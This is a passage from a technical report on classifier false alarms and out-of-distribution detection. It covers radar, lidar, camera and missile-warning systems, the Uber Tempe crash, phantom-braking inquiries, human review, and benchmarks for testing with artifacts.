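These results are compatible with the earlier finding that artifacts correlated with a class are harder to detect, because the two findings concern different properties of the artifact and mostly different scores. An artifact correlates with a class if it contains something that the classifier treats as evidence for that class. This raises a logit, so maximum softmax probability and energy rate the input as familiar. An artifact with the colour of a lesion doesn't necessarily raise a logit, and can instead move the features in directions that a distance score weights more heavily.

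A red mark might raise the classifier's confidence in "malignant" and still produce features unlike those of any lesion in the training data. Checking for low confidence would then miss the mark, but checking for a large Mahalanobis distance would detect it. If the mark's features instead matched those of a malignant lesion, both checks would miss it.

Correlations in the training data also affect distance scores. In the earlier example of dogs on grass, the average features for "dog" partly describe grass, so a cat on grass lies close to that average. Zohrabi and colleagues reduce this problem by giving each class several averages. Their method first assigns each training image to the nearest class average. It then groups the misclassified images of each class by the class they were mistaken for, regroups all the images around the resulting averages, and recalculates the averages. Dogs on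 snow can then have their own average. An input's OOD score is its distance to the nearest of these averages.

On five sets of images in which irrelevant features correlate with the classes, this method improved AUROC by an average of 4.7% over the next best method. It may also reject fewer unusual targets, because a dog on snow no longer has to resemble a typical dog on grass. But the method finds these groups through classification errors, so it could miss a group that the first averages classified correctly.

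The Invisible Gorilla Effect is not a reason to expect that a ghost becomes easier to detect as it becomes more like a pedestrian. The ink and charts added to the images shared the lesion's colour but not its shape or texture, whereas a third-order type-2 radar ghost copies every measurement of a real object. The study also varied only colour and brightness, and only in medical and industrial images, so the effect may not occur with echo strength or radial speed.

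### What ordinary data cannot teach

Some failures would remain even with a perfect score and unlimited training data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that if in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs may overlap, no method that learns only from in-distribution data can approach the lowest possible error rate for all possible OOD inputs.

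For example, suppose that targets have brightnesses spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that half of all inputs in operation are artifacts. If the artifacts all lie between 8 and 10, the best rule is to reject everything above 8. This rejects a fifth of the targets, so 10% of all decisions are wrong. If the artifacts instead lie between 0 and 2, the best rule is to reject everything below 2, and again 10% of decisions are wrong.

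A method that learns only from targets gets the same training data in both cases, so it must use the same rule in both. If it rejects everything above 8 and the artifacts are dim, 60% of its decisions are wrong. If it rejects both ends of the range, 20% are wrong in either case, which is twice the minimum. More training data would not help, because it would contain only targets.

Fang and colleagues also found that learning can be impossible even without overlap, depending on which rules the method can choose from. But they identified conditions under which learning is possible, some of which they consider realistic. Their result rules out a guarantee against every kind of out-of-distribution input, but a method can still work well against particular kinds.

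Li and colleagues argued more broadly in 2025 that neither output-based nor feature-based scores measure whether an input came from a different distribution. In their view, output-based scores measure the classifier's uncertainty about which known class to choose, while feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could identify images of dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

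To find out how much information the features contained, researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, although an ordinary detector could not be trained on the OOD images. The classifier still made errors on difficult sets, but it separated the two kinds of images better than the Mahalanobis distance did, so part of the problem lay in the choice of features to compare. Selecting the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but features selected for one set of OOD images worked worse on others.

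Li and colleagues found limits to several popular remedies too:

- Larger networks trained on more varied images did better, but even one trained on a huge collection from the internet left at least 5% error that no score based on its features could remove.
- Averaging over many possible networks becomes less useful as the training data grow, because the networks increasingly agree, even on OOD inputs.
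- An extra class for "anything else" worked only on objects similar to its examples. After training with cups and skyscrapers in that class, a network that otherwise recognised keyboards and porcupines rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Training a network to be unsure about a sample of unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of familiar objects.

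There seems to be no published rebuttal of this argument, but an earlier paper offers a partial solution. Zhang and Wischik's *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* defends the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under an OOD distribution and under the training distribution. In the two-bell-curve example, this ratio treats −2 and 2 correctly. Converting the data to decibels doesn't change it. However, someone has to supply a stand-in for the OOD distribution, and how well the ratio works depends on that choice. For known artifacts, a classifier trained with an artifact class already estimates a similar ratio.

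Li and colleagues say that it is often better for a classifier to cope with altered images than to reject them. Anthony and colleagues reply, in effect, that some artifacts hide the evidence a diagnosis needs, and that the system should then reject the image even if the classifier happens to get the answer right.

The criticism seems correct about what these scores measure, and it agrees with Fang's result that no score works in every case. The scores still have some use, since the Mahalanobis distance identified rulers with an AUROC of 0.77 without any rulers in the training data. But that result is weak evidence that it will identify other artifacts, as the results for black and purple ink show.

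### Sensors other than cameras

Most of this evidence comes from photographs. In the sea-radar experiments by Zang and colleagues, the network's confidence did not reliably indicate its error rate when the sea changed. Maximum softmax probability would probably be unreliable for detecting OOD inputs there too, although the researchers did not try to identify individual ones.

*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) tested out-of-distribution (OOD) detection on three-dimensional lung scans. A random forest using a network's features from around the suspected tumour detected OOD scans more accurately than scores based on logits. Limiting the logit scores to the same region did not improve them, so the gain seems to have come from the features. One weakness of the maximum logit is that it is computed separately for each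 small volume of the scan and ignores the overall size of the suspected tumour. A score computed separately for each radar or infrared cell might likewise miss that an artifact is the wrong size or shape for a target.

A distance score could help with the earlier example of an infrared satellite, in which the network gave a glint with a brightness of 10 a probability of almost 1 of being a missile. Suppose that missiles in the training data have an average brightness of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The glint is then 22 standard deviations from the average, so its D² is 484, and a system using the distance score would easily reject it. But the system would also reject a new type of missile with the same brightness, because its D² would be the same.

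### What a threshold costs

Researchers often set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, then report the share of out-of-distribution inputs that it also accepts. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on photographs and found that this share averaged more than 60% for scores based on logits.

Suppose a system with these rates receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar artifacts. It rejects 40 of the artifacts and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary inputs, so about 93% of its rejections are ordinary inputs. AUROC does not reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common the artifacts are.

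If the 95% applies to missiles alone, the filter rejects one missile in 20, or about three a year at the rate of 65 real events a year implied by the Space Force figures. If it applies to all the tracks in the training data, the filter could reject many more. Real events make up only 0.08% of tracks, so a filter could reject every missile and still accept more than 95% of tracks.

The same problem affects rare kinds of target. Suppose that 1% of the targets in the training data are wheelchair users, and the system rejects 60% of them but only 4.4% of the other targets. It still accepts 95% of targets overall. Developers would notice the difference only if they measured rejections separately for each group, and that measurement would be imprecise for a group with few examples.

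Unusual targets are likely to be rejected more often because they have fewer neighbours in the training data and may lie farther from the class average. In the photographs that Li and colleagues studied, familiar images showing several kinds of object also produced much less confident predictions, so scores based on logits had trouble separating them from OOD images. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a car that has to recognise European traffic signs. Its developers planned for rare European signs but not for Chinese ones. If a European sign appeared in only a few training images, however, the classifier may not have learned it. An OOD score may then flag both it and a Chinese sign, even though the car is supposed to obey the European one.

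## Acting on a doubtful detection

Some detections stay doubtful after every check, and the system must still decide whether to act on them. The right response depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false detection or ignoring a real one. A 5% chance that a detection is real may justify braking for a pedestrian, but it does not justify a counterattack in response to a missile.

### A threshold based on costs

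Let p be the probability that a detection is a real target, C_false the cost of acting when there is no target, and C_miss the cost of failing to act when there is one. If correct decisions cost nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false and not acting has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed target and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability that the target is real. Suppose failing to brake for a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking hard for nothing on an empty road. The threshold for emergency braking is then 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If a truck is following closely, needless braking might be 50 times as bad as on the empty road, which raises the threshold to 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. A car that monitors the traffic behind it could adjust its threshold accordingly.

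C_miss should include only the harm that braking would prevent. It is therefore lower when a pedestrian is so close that braking would barely slow the car before impact.

A threshold of 0.1% is hard to use in practice. The classifier would have to distinguish reliably between probabilities of 0.05% and 0.2%, and few developers have enough data to check this. Among its most doubtful detections, the car might also brake for nearly 1,000 false ones for every real pedestrian. Drivers would soon lose trust in such a system and switch it off, losing its protection entirely. The formula treats each decision separately, so the designers have to include this loss in C_false.

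A warning sent to an analyst has a much lower threshold, because a false one wastes only a few minutes. If missing a missile is 100,000 times as bad, the system should send a warning when the odds that a track is real exceed about 1 in 100,000. At the Space Force's published ratio of 1,200 false tracks to each real event, a track exceeds that threshold before a classifier examines it. The system should therefore discard a track only if the classifier lowers those odds by a factor of more than 83 (100,000/1,200). But each false warning does more harm as warnings accumulate, because an analyst who has already examined 200 tracks in a shift may give the next one less attention.

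### Waiting for more evidence

A system can also abstain, which means passing the case to a person or collecting more data. C. K. Chow derived the rule for this while working on machines that read printed characters. If abstaining costs C_wait, the system should abstain when p lies between

C_wait / C_miss and 1 − C_wait / C_false

and otherwise choose the cheaper of the other two options. In the example of the empty road, C_false is 1 and C_miss is 1,000. If C_wait is 0.1, the car should ignore detections below 0.01%, brake hard above 90%, and abstain in between. It could use that time to slow gently, alert the driver or take more radar scans. If abstaining costs as much as needless braking, it is never worthwhile.

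Chow's rule assumes that abstaining leads to the right answer at a fixed penalty. For a moving car, the penalty rises with every metre travelled. A car travelling at 20 m/s (45 mph) that can brake at 7 m/s² needs 28.6 m to stop. If it detects a possible pedestrian 30 m ahead, it can travel only 1.4 m further before it must brake to stop in time.

| Delay before braking | Distance left | Speed at the pedestrian |
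|---|---|---|
| None | 30 m | stops 1.4 m short |
| 0.15 s (three scans at 20 a second) | 27 m | 4.7 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 20 m | 11.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 10 m | 16.1 m/s |

If the pedestrian were 60 m away, the car could wait 1.5 seconds and still stop in time. Designers can therefore require a lot of confirmation at long range, but very little at short range.

To abstain, a system must also recognise that its data are poor. Incident reports led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, to examine this problem in a preliminary inquiry from October 2024 to March 2026. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with the driver-assistance software Full Self-Driving. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the suspected fault was that the software failed to detect that poor visibility had degraded its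 performance and failed to warn the driver appropriately.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle controlled by Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

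| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
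| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. After each change, it therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known motion. The software also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", and it did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators knew that pedestrians crossed this way, and their training included such cases.

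Much of the doubt about how to classify her was irrelevant to the decision. A car should avoid vehicles, bicycles and pedestrians alike, so the decision should have depended on the total probability that something solid would be in its way, which can be high even when no single class is likely. Uber's system instead discarded evidence about the object's movement when it was uncertain about the object's class.

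The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then withheld braking for one second. It was designed to do this whenever avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay was a form of abstention, since it gave the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

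After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed only if this could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the software slowed the car gradually. In terms of the cost rule, Uber had set C_miss to zero for every injury that hard braking would reduce but not prevent.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 m from the woman when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software limited how quickly deceleration could change, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Removing only the delay would have left an impact speed of roughly 30 to 35 mph. The limit and the four seconds lost to changing classifications seem to have mattered more than the delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 recognised the woman 4.5 seconds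 before impact and braked in time to avoid her.

Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The two companies considered it incompatible with Uber's self-driving system, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The investigators did not attribute the crash to a sensor artifact.

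The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The investigators accepted that a brief delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system expected to make errors. They objected that Uber had combined the delay with a policy of not braking just to make a crash less severe, and had few other safeguards.

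Uber later removed the delay, raised the limit on changes in deceleration to 20 m/s³ and kept Volvo's braking active. It reported no increase in false hard braking. This is only weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary, because Uber was now testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. The crash happened on a route where it tested at up to 45 mph.

### Braking with nothing ahead

Many Tesla owners reported the opposite error. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into sudden braking in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) cites 354 complaints and an estimated 416,000 vehicles. By the time NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026, it covered 695,000 vehicles. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), cites 1,182 complaints to the regulator and 25,731 reports to Tesla.

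Drivers typically described their cars slowing by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. The braking came from the cruise control and the more advanced driver-assistance functions, not from the separate emergency braking system. Most drivers overrode it by pressing the accelerator. The cars did not stop completely or leave their lanes, and NHTSA identified no collisions.

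These reports give a rough idea of C_false. The 25,900 reports left after removing duplicates included no collisions. For a random sample of such events, the rule of three would put the collision rate below about 1 in 8,600. This sample was not random, since many drivers presumably reported nothing, but a driver who had crashed would have had more reason to report than one who was only startled. Needless braking of this kind therefore seems to have carried a low risk of collision, at least while drivers were paying attention.

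The cause is less clear. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, and some of Tesla's data was consistent with a link to its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But the closing document does not establish what the software detected, so there is no official basis for attributing these events to sensor artifacts. If shadows were responsible, the cameras recorded something real and the software misinterpreted it.

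Tesla released updates in February and March 2022 to reduce the unexpected braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints had risen around a recall, the opening of the inquiry and related news coverage, so some of the drop may reflect waning interest, but the drop is so large that the cars probably did improve. NHTSA does not report whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles. It notes that closing the inquiry is not a finding that no defect exists.

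Eleven French drivers filed a joint complaint at the court in Aix-en-Provence on the day the inquiry closed, according to the date in Virgilio's *La frenata fantasma si espande a macchia d'olio*. They allege violent and unjustified braking in six models: the Citroën C4, Dacia Bigster, Ford Focus, Peugeot 308, Skoda Kodiaq and Volkswagen Tiguan. Caradisiac's *Freinages fantômes* traces the affair to August 2025, when a Peugeot 208 stopped abruptly on a motorway and caused a serious collision. If the braking was needless, C_false can be much higher than the American reports suggest. A Volvo EX90 also braked to a halt during a test by a Caradisiac journalist, and pressing the accelerator did not override the braking.

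Automatic emergency braking, compulsory on new cars since 2024, is suspected of causing phantom braking. *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’* (Topalidou, 2026) reports that the Transport Ministry is investigating possible software or sensor faults. The ministry had published no findings when Caradisiac reported on the complaint. The government's online form, SSMVM's *Signalements freinages intempestifs*, asks drivers which assistance functions their car has and lets them answer that they don't know. Such reports can reveal a pattern, but the vehicle's recorded data would be much better evidence of what its sensors detected.

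Even less is known about two fatal crashes on American freeways in October 2025. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* describes a Tesla that stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, where a pickup truck hit it, and a 2020 Model 3 that stopped on Interstate 4 in Florida. Both Tesla drivers died. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to partly redacted reports Tesla had filed, which suggest that driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes its use before the Mesa crash as verified. Neither account establishes why the cars stopped. The crashes also differ from the complaints in the NHTSA inquiry, none of which involved a car coming to a complete stop.

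### Human review

Designers often pass doubtful detections to a person, but people also make more mistakes when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

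Some of those misses were hasty mistakes. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their answers. But *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* (Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe, 2009) found that it persisted in harder searches. At the published ratio, fewer than 0.1% of missile-warning tracks are real, which in one respect makes them harder still.

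Frequent false alarms also make people less likely to respond. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave volunteers a task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the volunteers matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be real. If a person responds to a quarter of alarms and can't tell which are real, three-quarters of the real ones get no response, so the combined recall of person and detector is 25% even if the detector's own recall is perfect.

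Precision can be lower than that in practice. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports that 88.8% of 12,671 abnormal-rhythm alarms from heart monitors in intensive-care units were false. Nurses can check an alarm by looking at the patient, whereas an analyst can see a distant missile only through other sensors.

A classifier can reduce the number of alarms, but its answer may also influence the reviewer, an effect known as automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this effect by showing 27 radiologists breast X-rays with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.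 A score of 0.99 beside a sunlit cloud may well influence a reviewer in the same way.

Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the classifier's score, but this takes longer. With 6,500 tracks a month, a new one arrives on average every seven minutes. A driver has much less time. At Tempe, the operator had 0.2 seconds after the alert. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found that drivers in a simulator took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency.

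The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact, even without an alert. But this operator had completed the same route 73 times under automatic control, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving on the last trip looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. The investigators considered such inattention a typical effect of supervising automation. Uber had recently replaced its two-person crews with single operators, so nobody else in the car was watching the road.

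Airports try to keep screeners alert by inserting pictures of fictitious weapons among the real luggage images. This raises the apparent base rate and lets airports measure how many weapons the screeners miss. Inserting false targets is dangerous in missile warning because operators could mistake a test for an attack. In November 1979, data from a training scenario entered the live American warning system, and operators briefly saw what looked like a large Soviet attack.

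### Machine learning in nuclear early warning

The case for machine learning starts with how little time leaders have to decide. They have only the part of a missile's thirty-minute flight that remains after sensors detect it and officers assess the warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, argued in 2024 that AI could process information faster and give leaders more time, while humans still made the decision. A classifier that removed false tracks could also leave officers with fewer false alarms to assess.

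In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that faster and stealthier weapons could leave a president too little time to respond, so the United States should develop an automated response system. Their proposal addresses the risk of responding too late, but it also removes the person who might recognise a false alarm.

Critics reply that a classifier can't learn what a nuclear missile attack looks like from real examples, because none has ever occurred. Developers can use test launches and simulations, but a simulated attack reflects their assumptions about how an enemy would behave. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) raises the lack of data and also warns that operators may trust an automated warning too much. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that some experts thought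 even a capable system might be unsafe, because an adversary could manipulate its training data or inputs.

False positives are especially dangerous here because real attacks are so rare. Suppose that, in peacetime, one alarm in a million accompanies a real attack, and that a classifier's warning is 1,000 times as likely in an attack as in a false alarm. After the warning, the probability of an attack is only 0.1%, far below the 50% threshold for launching that applies if a mistaken launch is as bad as a failure to respond. In a crisis, however, leaders might put the initial probability at 1%. The same warning from the same sensor and classifier would then raise it to 91%, well above the threshold. Petrov's belief that a surprise attack was unlikely protected against such an error, but leaders might not share that belief during a war.

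How much a country stands to lose by waiting matters as much as how reliable the warning is. A country whose submarines can retaliate after an attack can wait for nuclear detonations before responding, as Soviet procedure apparently required. A country that expects to lose most of its weapons in the first strike has more reason to launch on a warning. Faster processing helps only if leaders use the time it saves to deliberate or seek other evidence, and they lose that time if their plans come to assume a faster decision.

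The disagreement is partly about different tasks. Machine learning could reasonably help decide whether a track is a missile or a sunlit cloud, because there is plenty of real data on clouds and some on launches. But there are no real examples of a nuclear attack from which to learn whether several missiles amount to one, and more data on clouds won't supply them. The critics therefore seem right about the second task. Their argument is weaker against the first, where the main risk is missing a new type of missile.

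Official commitments mostly concern the final decision. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should retain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both informing and carrying out the president's decision. That wording may or may not cover a filter that discards doubtful tracks. Such a filter could remove a track that humans needed to examine, even if they made every later decision.

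## Testing with artifacts and rare events

Before developers let a classifier brake a car or discard a missile track, they need to know how often it will mistake artifacts for targets. For each kind of artifact, the false-alarm rate is the rate at which the artifact occurs multiplied by the probability that the classifier accepts it as a target. Tests that add artifacts to the data measure only this probability. Recordings of ordinary operation reflect both quantities, but they may contain too few artifacts to measure either.

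### Corruption benchmarks

To make a corruption benchmark, researchers copy an ordinary dataset and degrade the copy in standard ways. They train a network on the clean data and test it on the degraded copy. *Robo3D* (2023) provides such copies for lidar, with three severities for each of eight corruptions: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk, incomplete echoes and a change of sensor.

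Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues used these copies to test networks that assign every lidar point to a class (*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, 2026). The score for each class is the number of points correctly assigned to it, divided by the number that belong to the class, were assigned to it, or both. The table gives the average score across classes, in per cent, for the copy made from the driving dataset nuScenes. The average over all eight corruptions is calculated from the published scores.

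| Network | Clean data | Crosstalk | Motion blur | All eight corruptions | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinkowskiNet | 73.5 | 26.6 | 73.4 | 56.4 | 100.0 |
| FRNet | 75.1 | 65.8 | 39.9 | 60.5 | 103.7 |
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1 | 67.3 | 34.9 | 59.9 | 105.7 |

HARP-NeXt performed well with crosstalk and badly with motion blur, while MinkowskiNet did the opposite. The crosstalk results reversed on a copy of SemanticKITTI, which comes from a denser lidar. There, MinkowskiNet had the best score of all the networks, 58.3, and HARP-NeXt scored 43.8.

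The last column is the benchmark's main summary figure, and lower is better. It divides a network's error under each corruption by MinkowskiNet's, then averages the eight ratios. Motion blur barely lowered MinkowskiNet's score, so HARP-NeXt's error under motion blur is 2.4 times as large, which outweighs HARP-NeXt's much smaller error under crosstalk. By this measure MinkowskiNet is the most robust of the three networks, although it has the lowest average score on corrupted data.

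Averaging over classes can also hide poor performance on the class that matters most. FRNet had the highest score on clean SemanticKITTI data, but when Abou Haidar and colleagues merged the classes into seven broad groups, it scored 55.6 on people and cyclists, compared with 83.5 for MinkowskiNet.

Most of the corruptions weaken, move or remove the returns from real objects. Some benchmarks add false points, but these rarely resemble an object. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) describes a corruption that scatters extra points evenly through space, up to 50% of the original number. Suppose a scan has 100,000 points and the scene measures 100 m by 100 m by 5 m. The 50,000 extra points would average one per cubic metre, or about one in a space the size of a person. A pedestrian's reflection in glass can contain dozens of points in the shape of a person.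 A network could ignore all the scattered points and still classify the reflection as a pedestrian.

*MultiCorrupt* (2024) applies synthetic corruptions to camera and lidar data together. The nearest equivalent for radar ghosts may be the recordings by Kraus and colleagues, which contain false objects that a radar actually recorded, but only from 21 staged scenarios.

The size of a benchmark can also be misleading. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, created 1,122,150 examples by degrading 7,481 scenes in 25 ways at six severities. Each scene therefore appears in 150 versions, and a building that confuses a detector in one version will probably do so in many of the others.

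Abou Haidar and colleagues recommend adding realistic corruptions to the training data. This may well make networks more robust, but developers who train on a benchmark's own corruptions can no longer use that benchmark to test how a network handles unfamiliar corruptions.

### Simulated artifacts

Researchers can also simulate a particular artifact. For radar, a ray tracer follows simulated rays from surface to surface through a three-dimensional model of a scene until they return. Each returning path has a length, a direction and a frequency shift, so ghosts appear without anyone programming them. In a scene with 20 flat surfaces, a ray can reach a pedestrian by up to 20 routes with one bounce, 380 with two and 7,220 with three, so simulators usually stop after a few bounces.

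The strength of a ghost is harder to predict than its position. It depends on what the surfaces are made of, how dirty they are, and whether overlapping echoes strengthen or cancel each other. At a wavelength of 3.9 mm, a 2 mm error in the length of one path is enough to turn strengthening into cancellation, and few models of a street are that accurate. So a ray tracer can show where a ghost might appear, but it predicts much less reliably whether the ghost will cross the detection threshold.

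Simulated glare has a similar problem. In a real camera, stray light and light from the scene reach the sensor together, before the sensor saturates and the software adjusts the contrast. A flare pasted onto a finished photograph skips these steps, so a classifier may react to signs of editing that no real camera would produce.

Simulation lets researchers produce the same scene with and without the artifact, which makes small effects easier to detect. Suppose a detector reports a false pedestrian in 100 of 1,000 scenes without glare and in 118 of 1,000 with glare. If these were two separate sets of scenes, the difference of 18 could easily be chance, since random variation would typically produce a difference of about 14. Now suppose they are the same 1,000 scenes, and glare caused a false alarm in 20 of them and prevented a false alarm in two others. If glare had no effect, a split this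 uneven would occur only about once in 8,000 tests.

### The stop-sign study

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used the driving simulator CARLA to test how sun, fog and obstructions affect the detection of a stop sign (*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2026). The simulated car approached the sign at 30 mph. At each distance, the researchers averaged the confidence of five image detectors, all trained on ordinary photographs. The detectors passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 m of the sign, the distance it needed to stop on a dry road.

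The first 972 scenarios combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four levels of obstruction, including none. The second set of 1,056 used more extreme weather, more kinds of obstruction and altered signs. Fog and sun height had the most effect of the weather settings. The detectors passed easily in clear weather with an unobstructed sign. The table shows five of the failures.

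| Scenario | Confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which confidence finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, sign partly behind an ambulance | about 0 | 13.55 m |
| Tree in front of the sign, heavy rain, 57% fog, low sun | 0.70 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear weather, high sun | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear weather, sun straight ahead | 0.40 | about 8 m |
| Altered sign, 71% fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

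Vassilev and colleagues attribute the fourth failure to the altered sign and severe glare together. But confidence at the stopping distance was no lower than with a high sun, so the altered sign probably explains most of the failure. They also placed the sun 10° below the horizon, which they treat as night elsewhere. A real sun there cannot dazzle a camera. The comparison with fog is more convincing because confidence fell from 0.40 to 0.02, although the sun was also lower in that scenario.

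If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four must average 0.94 for the overall average to reach the strict pass mark of 0.75. A failure therefore doesn't mean that every detector missed the sign. The researchers also chose their detailed examples to illustrate failures, so the examples are weak evidence of how common failures were across the 2,028 scenarios.

CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its camera images stay sharp at speeds that would blur real ones. Some of the lost confidence may therefore come from the simulator, though the car easily passed the test in clear weather, which suggests that the simulator's general appearance was not the main problem. Vassilev and colleagues also made two runs with a real car while a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, average confidence fell from about 0.85 to 0.15 when the car was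 10 m away, and recovered just before the stopping distance. At 25 mph, it was close to zero at the stopping distance and reached 0.75 about 6 m too late. The same kinds of failure evidently occur outside the simulator, but two runs can't show whether they are as frequent there.

Every scenario contained a real stop sign, so the study measured misses and late detections. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to simulate the same fog and glare in scenes with no sign.

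### Replaying recorded data

In a replay test, developers run the classifier on recorded sensor data and count its detections. In shadow mode, they run it live in a car that a person or older software controls. The data contain whatever artifacts the sensors produced, including kinds nobody thought to simulate. If the recording is continuous, the artifacts occur at their natural rate.

Reviewers still have to decide which detections were false. To save work, they may look only at moments when the classifier disagreed with the driver or the older software, but they then miss errors the classifier shared with either one. A recording also lacks any data the sensor discarded. DSP satellites discarded nearly all their data before transmission, so no replay could show how a new classifier would have handled the discarded data. In a driving test, the recording can't show what would have happened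 after the classifier triggered braking, because the real car kept going.

Replay results also depend on how developers divide the recordings between training and testing. Suppose a car waits for 10 seconds beside a glass shopfront, while a lidar that scans 20 times a second records 200 nearly identical scans. If developers assign scans at random, with 80% for training, about 160 go into the training set and 40 into the test set. The network can memorise this one reflection and get all 40 right, yet fail at the next shopfront. Developers can prevent this by keeping all the data from some places out of training. They should also hold back all the data from some devices, since a scratch on a lens appears in every image it takes. The same applies to whole periods of time, since seasons change and instruments age.

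Mobilia and Guidi's random forest outperformed the search program when they split the data randomly into training and test sets. When they instead trained it on data from April to October 2019 and tested it on data from the following November to March, it did only about as well as the search program.

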